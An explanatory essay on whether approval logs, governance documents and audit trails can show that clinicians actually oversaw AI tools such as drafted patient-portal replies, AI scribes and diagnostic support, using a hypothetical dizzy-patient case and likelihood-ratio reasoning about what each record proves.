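# Can approval logs, governance documents and audit trails prove human oversight of AI in healthcare?

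## Clinical AI, human oversight and the records kept of it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare means that people monitor an AI system and its outputs and can question, correct, override or stop it. Hospitals, insurers and software suppliers commonly promise it, and some laws require it. As proof, these organisations usually offer process records: approval logs, which name the people who accepted an output or a system; governance documents, such as policies and risk assessments; and audit trails, which are time-stamped lists of actions that computer systems keep automatically. Critics hold that these records show only that people intended to oversee the AI or completed the formal steps, not that they exercised judgement or could have stopped an error. Defenders answer that without records nobody could check oversight at all.

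### Four uses of AI

Diagnostic support software helps a clinician find or name a disease. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, include in this category screening, triage, disease detection and differential diagnosis, which means choosing between conditions that could explain the same findings. The output is typically a score, a warning or a marked area on a scan, and a clinician decides what to do about it.

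Disagreeing with an AI tool creates extra work and risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. An override is a decision to reject, change or disregard an AI output. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag, they have to complete extra documentation, reassure the patient and justify skipping a biopsy, and they risk harming the patient if the tool was right.

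An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then generates a clinical note from the transcript, often with letters and clinical codes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve these outputs before any further action. Errors can be hard to see. If a scribe drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the note is wrong but still fluent, complete and perfectly formatted (Fairweather, 2026, *Who audits the AI scribe?*).

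Health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages in response to clinicians' workload. Many US patients write to their clinicians through an online portal attached to their health record, and these messages rose by 153 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NYU Langone's *Digital health tools are reshaping healthcare*. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how an early version worked at Stanford in the summer of 2023. Selected messages went to Epic, the company behind Stanford's record system, where a language model sorted each one into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork) that determined the prompt. A model then wrote a draft from the patient's message, a few items in the chart such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the message and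 the draft on one screen and could start with the draft or a blank reply. The method has since spread to other correspondence. At Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, clinicians use an Epic tool to draft notes that explain test results to patients (Memorial Hermann, 2026).

Insurers use software outside the clinic to check claims and requests for advance approval of treatment against the rules of the patient's plan. The software either clears a case or queues it for a nurse or physician working for the insurer, who may decide from the file alone. A wrong refusal can delay or prevent treatment.

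In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28 percent of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, 19 percent to draft portal replies and 17 percent for assistive diagnosis. The share using it to draft portal replies was 9 percent in 2024.

### Where people oversee these systems

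A physician oversees a single output by correcting a draft. A team oversees the running system by following error reports and deciding whether to change the model, and a committee oversees deployment by deciding whether clinicians get the tool. Different people do these jobs at different times, and a hospital can do one well while neglecting another.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for specialists in health information, makes a similar division in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. The usual phrase for oversight, "human-in-the-loop", is in AMIA's view "widely endorsed but poorly defined", so AMIA splits it into four loops:

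- The clinical loop is the point of care: who enters the prompt, who receives and interprets the output, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it.
- The learning loop covers the system in use: who monitors performance, detects drift (a change in how well the model works over time), manages updates and bears responsibility when the model changes.
- The governance loop is about approval: which tools an organisation deploys and where, who approves them, on what evidence and with what trade-offs.
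- The design loop brings clinicians and patients into the making and refinement of the tool, and so affects what a reviewer will later see on the screen.

The clinical loop corresponds to the single output, the learning loop to the running system, and the governance loop to the decision to deploy. AMIA wrote its positions for clinical decision support, so they do not cover claims sorting, although an insurer's software has the same levels. AMIA looks beyond the clinical loop because clinicians train for years in medicine but hardly at all in computation, and they have limited information about the tool when they use it. For AMIA, a rule that a "clinician checks output" is therefore "not enough".

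Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use "human-in-the-loop" only for systems whose outputs staff review before use. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the software acts first and staff review selected cases afterwards. In an automated system, people handle the cases that the software passes to them. The type of system determines what data exist later. Review before use can leave edits, rejections and review times, while review afterwards leaves escalations, findings and corrections. A drafted reply that a physician must send belongs to the first type, so its oversight should be among the easier kinds to check from records.

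### What each kind of record contains

An approval log records when someone accepts an AI output or a whole AI system. For a single output, the reviewer signs off, usually with a click or an electronic signature, and the software stores the reviewer's name, the item and the time. For a whole system, the approver is more often a committee or an executive, and the entry gives the product, the date, the decision and perhaps some conditions. Front-line staff may depend on the record of a system's approval. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises professionals to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it.

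Managers, safety officers and committees usually write governance documents before a system goes live and revise them later. A typical document names an owner, the risks, the control for each risk and a review date. NHS England expects an organisation that adopts an AI scribe to appoint a clinical safety officer and to produce a safety case (a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough to use), a hazard log, a monitoring framework and a data protection impact assessment. These requirements appear in the second version of its guidance and, according to Fairweather, in the third, of November 2026. NHS England wants continuing audits of clinical documentation, but Fairweather complains that nobody has specified how many AI-drafted notes to check, how often, against what reference, or what error rate is acceptable.

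The record system generates audit trails automatically as people work. The *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes them as recording who accessed the system, when, from where and what they did, including viewing part of a chart or printing it. Ordinary users do not see these trails, though lawyers in malpractice cases can. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces some rows from an Epic system, each giving a worker's identifier, a patient's identifier, an action and a time. One row shows worker A performing "CHART REVIEW MEDICATIONS TAB SELECTED" on patient 1's record at 2:22:23 on April 5, 2020.

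In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria for record systems. Under ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, a certified system must capture enough to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a patient's chart, so that it is possible to find out who altered what. ONC at first also wanted audit reports to support "duration of access", meaning how long a user spent in a record, but later removed this from testing and certification. Analysts who want to know how long a review took generally have to work it out from the time between log entries.

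### One reply and its records

In a hypothetical case, a patient writes through the portal that a new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy when she stands up, and asks whether to keep taking it. The AI software drafts a friendly reply saying that dizziness is common in the first weeks and that she can raise it at her next appointment. Her physician opens the message, starts with the draft, changes a few words and sends it. Hospitals have described real deployments in enough detail to show what records this would leave.

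At the level of the single output, the audit trail would hold rows something like these:

| Time | User | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:02:10 | Physician 417 | 2093 | Message viewed |
| 16:02:52 | Physician 417 | 2093 | Start with draft selected |
| 16:03:31 | Physician 417 | 2093 | Reply sent |

Garcia and colleagues measured time using log data of this type. They defined read time as the time from the last view of the message to the choice of how to reply (42 seconds here), and write time as the time from that choice to sending (39 seconds here). If the physician had opened the medication list in between, the audit trail would normally contain another row.

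A physician approves an AI-drafted reply by sending it, which records their name and the time in the approval log. The message may also include a statement that it was reviewed. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain that ends by stating that a named person "reviewed and edited" the message. The software wrote that line as part of the draft. The physician did then cut the draft from 103 words to 59, but the statement would have been the same if nobody had edited it.

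A separate set of records covers how the system runs, including its prompt settings, upgrade notes and usage statistics. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) reports that Emory Healthcare has replaced the model behind its drafted replies several times since 2024. After Emory moved to GPT-5.1 in April 2026, drafts became wordy and tended to add guidance in case symptoms got worse. Emory's team then added a standing instruction to leave out precautionary advice about urgent or emergency care unless explicitly told to include it. For a dizzy patient, that decision could matter as much as anything her physician did in 81 seconds. Her chart would not show it, so an auditor would have to look in the prompt settings and upgrade notes. As for usage, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) drew on the audit logs of 75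 professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4 percent of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024.

Emory could document its decision to deploy with its validation of 200 messages in August 2024 and the go/no-go call before the September launch. It could also show that each user had completed a training course, passed a competency quiz and attested that they understood AI's limitations, because Epic requires all three before giving access to the drafts. Snider also describes a written policy that staff should try to phone patients whose messages mention symptoms that need further investigation. The physician has to judge whether dizziness on a new medication is such a symptom.

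### Automation bias and the outsider's question

Suppose the patient fell the week before, and a note from an emergency department mentions it. A model that receives only selected items and the last clinic note, as at Stanford, might never have had that information, but the physician could have found it. If the physician accepted the draft without looking, or knew of the fall and deferred to the draft anyway, that would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence.

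In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing AI drafts. They reported automation bias even though the drafts were generally accurate. A *Lancet* article excerpted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* attributes this bias to working conditions as well as psychology, and points to countries where clinicians have very large patient loads and little time.

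The closest match to the dizzy patient's case is a simulation by Biro and colleagues. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with AI drafts, 4 of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians submitted 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited. Physicians can also miss errors because of haste or a gap in knowledge, so that figure does not measure automation bias alone.

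Biro and colleagues knew which drafts were wrong because they had set up the test. A regulator, an accreditor or the patient's lawyer lacks that knowledge and has only three rows of an audit trail, a physician's name, some upgrade notes and a folder of policies and training certificates. Even the edits are ambiguous. Poursoltan and colleagues note that light editing may reflect "either model accuracy or insufficient scrutiny". What can an outsider conclude from these records about whether oversight operated for this one reply, for the running system and for the decision to deploy it?

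## When human oversight counts as having operated

Operational oversight is oversight that takes place in daily use and can change what happens. For the reply to the dizzy patient, it would mean that her physician checked the draft before sending it and could have rewritten it, thrown it away or phoned her instead. Organisations often point instead to a clinician having been present, approved the output or been responsible for it. These are easier to show, but all of them can be true even when no oversight took place.

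### Presence, approval and formal responsibility

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human in the loop as someone whose action the process needs to produce any output. They compare this role to a gate and an overseer's to a switch, because an overseer can stop or redirect a process that would run without them. A compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine it has become, so a physician who has to press "send" is in the loop whether or not they read the draft. But Baum and Laux deny that approving every case without judgement makes someone an overseer.

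Taken strictly, this puts oversight outside the loop, which fits healthcare badly because the clinician who signs an AI-drafted note is often the only person who will read it before it takes effect. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they warn that people who have to keep a process moving find it harder to assess it with detachment. The dizzy patient's physician is in that position, because they want to clear the inbox and are also the one person likely to notice that the draft is wrong.

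Research on nursing gives little reason to assume that a professional's presence amounts to oversight. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 reports on AI systems, 13 of which covered systems that met their definition of agentic AI (roughly, software that pursues a goal over several steps and adjusts as it goes). Only two of the 13 evaluated nurses working with the AI in live care. They write that having a professional at the end of a workflow does not by itself show that the professional's review was informed, timely, independent or sufficient to control the risk.

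Approval is more definite than presence because it is an act. But *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint can satisfy an organisation's procedural requirements without much changing the algorithm's influence on decisions.

Formal responsibility means answering for the outcome. Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that deploys a high-risk system, usually the hospital, must assign oversight to a person with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) points out that this leaves the clinician accountable for overseeing a system that the developer designed and the hospital deployed, under instructions that the clinician cannot independently verify. Naming someone in a policy can make them responsible, but it does not give them the time or information they need for oversight.

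### Four conditions for a real check

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four conditions for meaningful oversight in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, reviewers need knowledge of the system, enough time to check its output, the authority to dispute its advice and a practical way to intervene. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) reports the commentary's own terms as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. The term "cognitive space" suggests that reviewers need free attention as well as time.

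In the dizzy patient's case, the physician would need to know that the model may have had no information about her fall, and would need enough time to check the chart. Physicians answering their own patients almost certainly have the authority, though a medical assistant working through the same inbox might not. Practical ability depends on mundane things such as a blank-reply button and a free phone line. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* extends this requirement beyond the moment of decision to include being able to suspend or reverse the consequences.

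A reviewer can have authority on paper without being able to intervene. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-options" in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* for choices that only seem to make a difference. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace where others disregard the reviewer's actions by default.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive) and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. Van de Sande and colleagues do not list intentions by name among their conditions. The omission matters because a physician could have knowledge, time, authority and a working "discard" button, and still send drafts unread because the department rewards an empty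 inbox.

Pressure can also weaken a reviewer's good intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding the AI when they doubt they could justify it. An endocrinologist who wants to disregard an AI warning about a thyroid nodule faces much the same deterrent.

Both lists come from argument rather than measurement. They are a good guide to where oversight can fail, but they contain no estimate of how often it does or how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that threshold open because overseeing a tool that sorts mail and overseeing one that reads scans require different amounts of knowledge and control.

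### Oversight asymmetry

A hospital could meet all of these conditions in general and still assign a particular reviewer a check that they cannot perform. Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where a person has the job of checking an AI output and fixing its errors, but not enough time, knowledge or power within the organisation to do that job well. They compare a single checking duty with the capacities of the reviewer assigned to it.

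The comparison has five elements: the responsibility assigned, the effort that checking takes, access to the necessary records and context, the time available, and the authority to have a detected problem acted on. Atiku and colleagues do not combine these into a score. A single shortfall is enough if it stops the reviewer from detecting, correcting or escalating a problem. An AI error or a complaint about workload alone is not enough, and heavy responsibility is not a problem if the checking is manageable.

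The same physician can therefore provide real oversight of one draft and only nominal oversight of the next. A glance is enough to verify a draft that confirms an appointment. To verify the advice about dizziness, the physician has to know what else has happened to the patient, and finding out may take longer than they have for each message. A certificate of AI training doesn't show which drafts the physician was able to verify.

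Reviewers do not need authority to make the final decision if they can reliably reach someone who has it. In one account reported by Atiku and colleagues, nurses and physicians on a neonatal unit thought it unsafe to send a baby home. Every nurse declined to sign the discharge, but it went ahead after another department approved it and the nurse manager completed the paperwork. In another account, a paediatric nurse practitioner could not discharge patients alone, but a senior physician always reviewed the case before the patient left. Atiku and colleagues see no asymmetry in the second case.

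Neither account involved AI, and the evidence for oversight asymmetry is thin. Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 public Reddit threads, of which 49 contributed to their findings and only seven were mainly about AI documentation or communication. They could not verify who the contributors were, and they observed no deployed system. They acknowledge these limits and offer oversight asymmetry as a proposition for others to test. It can help frame a question about a particular reviewer, but it cannot support any claim about how common the problem is.

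### The charge of symbolic reassurance

In the June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint that HIFA excerpted, Abulibdeh and colleagues go further, arguing that human-in-the-loop oversight in healthcare works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". One reason is that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an algorithm. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization advise that clinicians should review and approve AI outputs, and Toro-Tobon objects to this advice on similar grounds. It assumes that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex software while looking after patients.

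Abulibdeh and colleagues' other reasons concern inequality. They argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, and that a model of oversight built around a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. Better working conditions for the reviewer would not fix this. Suppose the drafts are slightly worse for patients who write in a second language. A physician with ample time might still find each draft acceptable, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of messages. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

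"Symbolic" is probably too strong a general description of human oversight of message drafts. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed many errors, but they changed more than half of the erroneous drafts in some way. We also can't tell whether a particular physician checked a particular reply from a judgment about human-in-the-loop oversight as a whole.

### Capacity, conduct and result

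Writers on oversight disagree about when it counts as having operated. Some judge it by what the reviewer was able to do, some by what the reviewer did, and some by the outcome.

Baum and Laux define an overseer by capacity, as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are also mostly about capacity. This approach is practical because a hospital can examine staffing, training and access rights before the first patient is involved, and can fix what is missing, but a capable reviewer may still do nothing.

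A definition by conduct requires the reviewer to have examined the output and formed a view of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, defining human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. It breaks monitoring into three requirements: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For the dizzy patient, the emergency department's note has to be in the chart, and the physician has to open it and connect the fall with the new tablet. Examination is therefore a matter of degree, and a physician who had the draft on screen for 42 seconds may have examined it closely or not at all.

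Gaube and colleagues consider oversight *effective* if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose more exact criteria in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, after an experiment with physicians and an AI that was made to fail. They suggest that oversight may count as successful if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the human alone.

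These criteria can give opposite answers. In the invented figures below, each number is the share of cases diagnosed correctly.

| AI alone | Physician alone | Physician with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the physician alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 88% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 80% | 65% | Yes | No |

In the top row, physicians overrode a very good tool too often, so their results were worse than the tool's alone but better than they would have been unaided. In the bottom row, physicians corrected some of a bad tool's errors but would have done better without it. Since Schlicker and colleagues offer the criteria as alternatives, a hospital could report success in both situations by choosing a criterion after seeing its own figures. To prevent this, the hospital would have to commit to one criterion beforehand or meet both.

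Both criteria also describe performance over many cases, so nobody can calculate either one for a single reply to a patient. Applying them requires knowing the right answers and how physicians perform without the tool.

### Three hard cases

A physician may carefully check every AI draft against the chart, find nothing wrong and send them all. This is oversight when judged by the physician's capacity and conduct, but it may not be when judged by the result. If the drafts were all correct, the physician and the AI together did exactly as well as the AI alone, so under a rule that requires improvement, a good reviewer would fail because the AI made no errors. Baum and Laux handle this case well with the idea of watchful non-intervention, in which the reviewer leaves the output unchanged but would have stopped a defective one. If some of the drafts were wrong and the physician agreed with those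 too, that condition was not met and the checking was not good enough.

It is harder to say whether oversight operated when a physician, at the end of a long clinic, sends an AI draft without reading it and the advice happens to be sound. Judged by the outcome, nothing went wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, so this case would not count. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) criticises grading by outcome because the grade then depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. It proposes grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when a person defers to an AI they can expect to perform better than they would.

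That rule is sensible for deciding whom to trust, but it does not capture oversight. If the drafts are on average better than what the physician would write, accepting all of them unread could be a good strategy, but nobody would be checking them. Requiring capacity does not exclude the case either, since the physician may have had all the knowledge, time and authority they needed. Sterz and colleagues could exclude a habitually careless physician for lacking fitting intentions, but hardly a conscientious one who lapses once at six in the evening, which would require defining oversight by conduct.

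Attentive conduct is also not enough when the reviewer has no power to change the outcome. The neonatal nurses recognised a danger and refused to sign, but the baby still went home. Sterz and colleagues would call a person in this position a mere observer, and observation alone, however close, is not operational oversight.

A reviewer's power also depends on what they are trying to change. A physician at Emory can rewrite any draft, but doing so does not remove the standing instruction that keeps advice about urgent care out of drafts. Atiku and colleagues distinguish authority over a single output from authority over recurring defects and the system's continued use. Oversight of one reply can therefore operate even if the physician has no say over the software that drafts later ones.

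### The definition that the question about records needs

An outsider judging process records needs to consider both what the reviewer did and what the reviewer was able to do. Oversight of an AI output operated if a reviewer examined the output before it took effect, closely enough that they would probably have noticed a serious error, and could then have prevented or corrected that error. By this definition, a physician who reviews carefully and always agrees has exercised oversight, but a physician who sends a good draft unread has not, nor have the nurses whom nobody listened to.

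Whether oversight operated does not depend on whether the reviewer caught the error, because a physician may read attentively, look in the right places and still miss something subtle. But results over many cases are evidence of whether a reviewer "would probably have noticed" an error. If a department's reviewers miss most of the serious errors in the cases they review, that claim is false for the department, however diligent they look.

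Oversight of the running system and oversight of the decision to deploy it happen at different times. Baum and Laux note that a periodic audit cannot change decisions already made, though it can change later ones. Oversight of the running system operated if someone followed its performance and could alter or withdraw it. Emory's team did something like this when it adjusted the instructions for its new model, whether or not the change was right. Oversight of the deployment operated if the people deciding examined the evidence and could have refused, which rules out a go/no-go meeting where approval was the only possible outcome.

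One objection is that this sets the bar too high, because it depends on what would have happened if a draft had been wrong. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of ways to test oversight, from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical studies of whether it is effective. Testing for the capacity to oversee is closer to a checklist, and a regulator might reasonably accept it when deciding whether a hospital may start using a tool. The regulator would then know that oversight was possible. But the dispute about records is over whether oversight happened, and equating oversight with capacity or approval would settle that question by definition.

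Whether human oversight operated in the dizzy patient's case depends on the decision context, meaning what her physician saw, knew and could do at the moment of decision. That includes whether the physician had seen the emergency department's note by 16:03:31, knew that the model might not have received it, and had a few minutes to phone the patient.

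## What each kind of record can establish

An outsider has to infer from the records whether the dizzy patient's physician checked the draft. A signature that every reviewer has to give is weak evidence, because careless reviewers sign too. The outsider can learn more from an entry that careless reviewers seldom leave.

### How far a record should change a belief

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. Forensic experts in England and Wales reason this way about fibres and glass, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) makes a calculated ratio the preferred way to express the strength of evidence. The regulator warns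 that a method may be unable to address the issue if the ratio would be near 1 whatever the expert found.

Suppose a department has careful reviewers, who check AI drafts against the patient's chart, and careless ones, who do not. An auditor picks one reply and initially sees a 50 percent chance that a careful reviewer handled it. The percentages in this table are invented.

| What the records contain | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers | Likelihood ratio | The 50% belief becomes |
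|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signature | 99% | 99% | 1 | 50% |
| An entry for opening the source chart | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | about 82% |
| No entry for opening the source chart | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | about 11% |

To update the belief, the auditor converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a percentage. A belief of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1. The chart entry raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, which is 4.5 chances out of 5.5, or about 82 percent. The signature has a ratio of 1, so the belief stays at 50 percent.

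*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale for medical tests, in which a likelihood ratio between 2 and 5 indicates a small increase in likelihood and one between 0.1 and 0.2 indicates a moderate decrease. With these figures, a missing chart entry in the audit trail is stronger evidence against a review than a present entry is for one.

The conclusion also depends on the auditor's starting belief. If the auditor thought that only 10 percent of replies got a careful check, the same chart entry would raise the probability that this reply got one to just 33 percent. The Forensic Science Regulator cautions experts about a related mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy. A chart entry that is 4.5 times more probable if the reviewer was careful does not make it 4.5 times more likely that the reviewer was careful.

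A hospital could get real percentages only by watching or testing its reviewers, and it would need different percentages for different kinds of draft. If a draft only confirms an appointment, careful reviewers would generate the chart entry almost as rarely as careless ones, so the ratio would fall towards 1.

### Five claims about one reply

The ratio also depends on the claim. A compulsory signature is good evidence that somebody using the physician's account sent the reply, but no evidence that they read it carefully. Forensic experts have the same problem when a fibre matches a suspect's coat. The match may help to show where the fibre came from, but whether the suspect attacked anyone is a separate question, and the court decides whether the attack was a crime. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that confusing these questions can lead to misleading testimony and wrong verdicts.

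Process records invite a similar confusion, because people use them to support at least five claims, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. The record is authentic. The system created it when it appears to have done, and nobody has altered it since.
2. The recorded event happened. The physician really did open the message, or the committee really did meet.
3. The reviewer had the information, time and authority to check the output and change it.
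4. The reviewer examined the output and exercised judgement.
5. The reviewer would have caught a serious error.

Oversight operated only if claims 3 to 5 are true. An auditor must first establish that the records are authentic and that the event occurred, because records that can't be trusted can't support any further conclusion. But a hospital can prove both without proving anything about the quality of the review.

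### Governance documents

A policy's version history can usually show that it is authentic, and dated minutes can show that a committee met. But a policy does not record what happened in any patient's care. Emory's rule about phoning patients with worrying symptoms, for example, does not show whether anyone phoned the dizzy patient.

Policies and role descriptions provide more evidence about information, time and authority, because they set out who may override an output and how much time the rota allows for checking. Such documents help to establish what financial auditors call design effectiveness. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, describes this as whether a control would meet its objectives if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed.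 Operating effectiveness is whether such people do operate it that way. A staffing plan that gives physicians three minutes per message is evidence of a good design, but it doesn't show whether they had that time on an evening when two physicians were off sick.

A policy's likelihood ratio for a single reply is close to 1, because careful and careless physicians work under the same policy. The ratio may be higher when an accreditor compares whole hospitals, because hospitals that write specific policies may be more likely to train their staff properly. Someone would have to measure that link before relying on it.

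Governance documents are much stronger evidence about the decision to deploy, because the committee makes that decision itself. Minutes might record that members questioned the validation results, demanded a change and postponed the launch. A committee that approved the product without scrutiny would be unlikely to leave minutes like that, but it could record the single word "approved" just as easily as a careful committee could.

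A committee's minutes may also record that staff have reported no errors. A year without reported errors could mean that reviewers caught the bad drafts, that there were no bad drafts, or that nobody noticed them, so it doesn't show that the review works. PCAOB staff take the same position in accounting, where an auditor who finds no misstatements cannot conclude from this that a control works and has to test it directly.

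### Approval logs

An approval log is good evidence that someone using a particular account accepted an output, and slightly weaker evidence of who that person was. In interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most hospital staff denied sharing their login details and the researchers never saw anyone do it, but five members of the support team said that it happened.

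A name helps establish authority, because an investigator can look up that person's role and permissions on the day. But the entry doesn't show what the person knew or how much time they had. As for judgement, according to the PCAOB alert, verifying that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether the control is effective.

The alert concerns managers who compare a company's results with forecasts and investigate large differences. To judge such a review, an auditor has to know whether the manager aimed to detect errors or only to explain differences, how detailed the comparison was, and how large a discrepancy had to be before the manager followed it up. The same questions apply to a physician's review of a draft. An approval log normally has no field to record whether the physician compared the draft with the chart or only read it for tone, or what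 would have made them stop.

Sign-off can be more informative if it requires something a careless reviewer is unlikely to supply. A physician who has to name the medication they checked will find it harder to approve a draft unread than one who only has to click. Even then, people under pressure may enter whatever the form requires. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, interviewed 12 nurses at a Chinese hospital. One nurse described ticking off a whole morning's patient-education items at noon. Another said that when the ward was busy and a patient seemed fine, nurses filled in an hourly observation from the readings at other times. These were nursing records, not approvals of AI outputs, and 12 interviews cannot show how common the practice is, but they do show that a completed entry doesn't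 prove the task was done.

### Audit trails

Audit trails are the best of the three at showing that an event happened, because the software records what people do as they do it. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with the times observers noted at 101 clinic visits, and the two were close for logging in and out. The log also contained every time point the researchers wanted from the record system, while the observers recorded the physician logging in at only 76 of the visits.

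An audit trail can expose some false entries in the chart. If a nurse ticks off a whole morning's patient teaching at noon, the chart may look orderly, but the trail would show that all the items were ticked within a minute or so.

Audit trails are less useful for assessing judgement because they were designed for other purposes. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* explains that US certification rules require record systems to keep them for security and privacy. They suit questions such as who opened a celebrity's chart. The *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* says lawyers in malpractice cases ask whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours after a colleague wrote it, which audit trails can also help answer.

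For the dizzy patient, an investigator would look for a row showing that her physician opened the emergency department's note before 16:03:31. If there is no such row, the physician probably did not read the note while answering her, though they might have read it the previous day or heard about the fall from a colleague. If there is one, the physician had the information on the screen, but it is less certain that they took it in. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, researchers logged 29 physicians as each reviewed three long patient histories. The researchers counted a clinical note as opened if it was displayed for more than five seconds, and stated that their timings did not capture whether a physician was reading, writing or thinking.

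Other researchers who work with these logs report similar limits. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reviewed the literature and found 22 articles reporting that logs miss activity outside the record system, 15 that other methods are needed to understand context and motivation, and 13 that logs have too little detail to follow complex work. A phone call to the dizzy patient might be the best evidence that her physician took the message seriously, but the log might not show it. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* adds that clinicians and researchers have to interpret the entries and check their conclusions against real behaviour, ideally by observing people at work.

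Several entries together can be stronger evidence than any one alone. Suppose the physician opened the emergency department's note and then changed "raise it at your next appointment" in the draft to "come in this afternoon because of your fall". It would be hard to make that edit without reading the note and thinking about it. When the physician leaves a draft unchanged, the auditor has no such evidence and may turn to review times or override rates, which have several possible explanations. No single trail can establish that the physician would have caught a serious error.

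### What a record needs to answer a yes-or-no question

Evidence can come in degrees, but a court or regulator eventually has to decide yes or no. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, July 2026), a technical report, proposes a criterion for when a record can settle a yes-or-no question.

Under Janssen's definition, a record is enough to answer a question only if a procedure can use it to return the correct yes or no in every case the question covers. The definition applies to findings about particular events and how they are related, such as whether protected data left a controlled system. It does not cover fairness or robustness, because those are properties of many decisions taken together.

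Each of these questions is about whether an event of a certain legal category stood in a particular relation to another event. Janssen argues that a record can establish the answer only if it contains two things. The first is typing, which assigns the recorded events to the categories that matter in law. The second is the relation on which the finding depends, such as who had authority over an action, which data an output came from, or whether a permission was still valid. Janssen holds that a record with neither can raise a suspicion but cannot establish the finding.

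One of Janssen's four worked examples is the question "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person had the authority and a usable window to intervene at the point of decision. A bare action log records the action, its time and whether the system permitted it. It does not show whether anyone with the power to override was available, or how long they had. At a minimum, Janssen would add the state of that person's authority and the window for intervention, both tied to the moment of decision.

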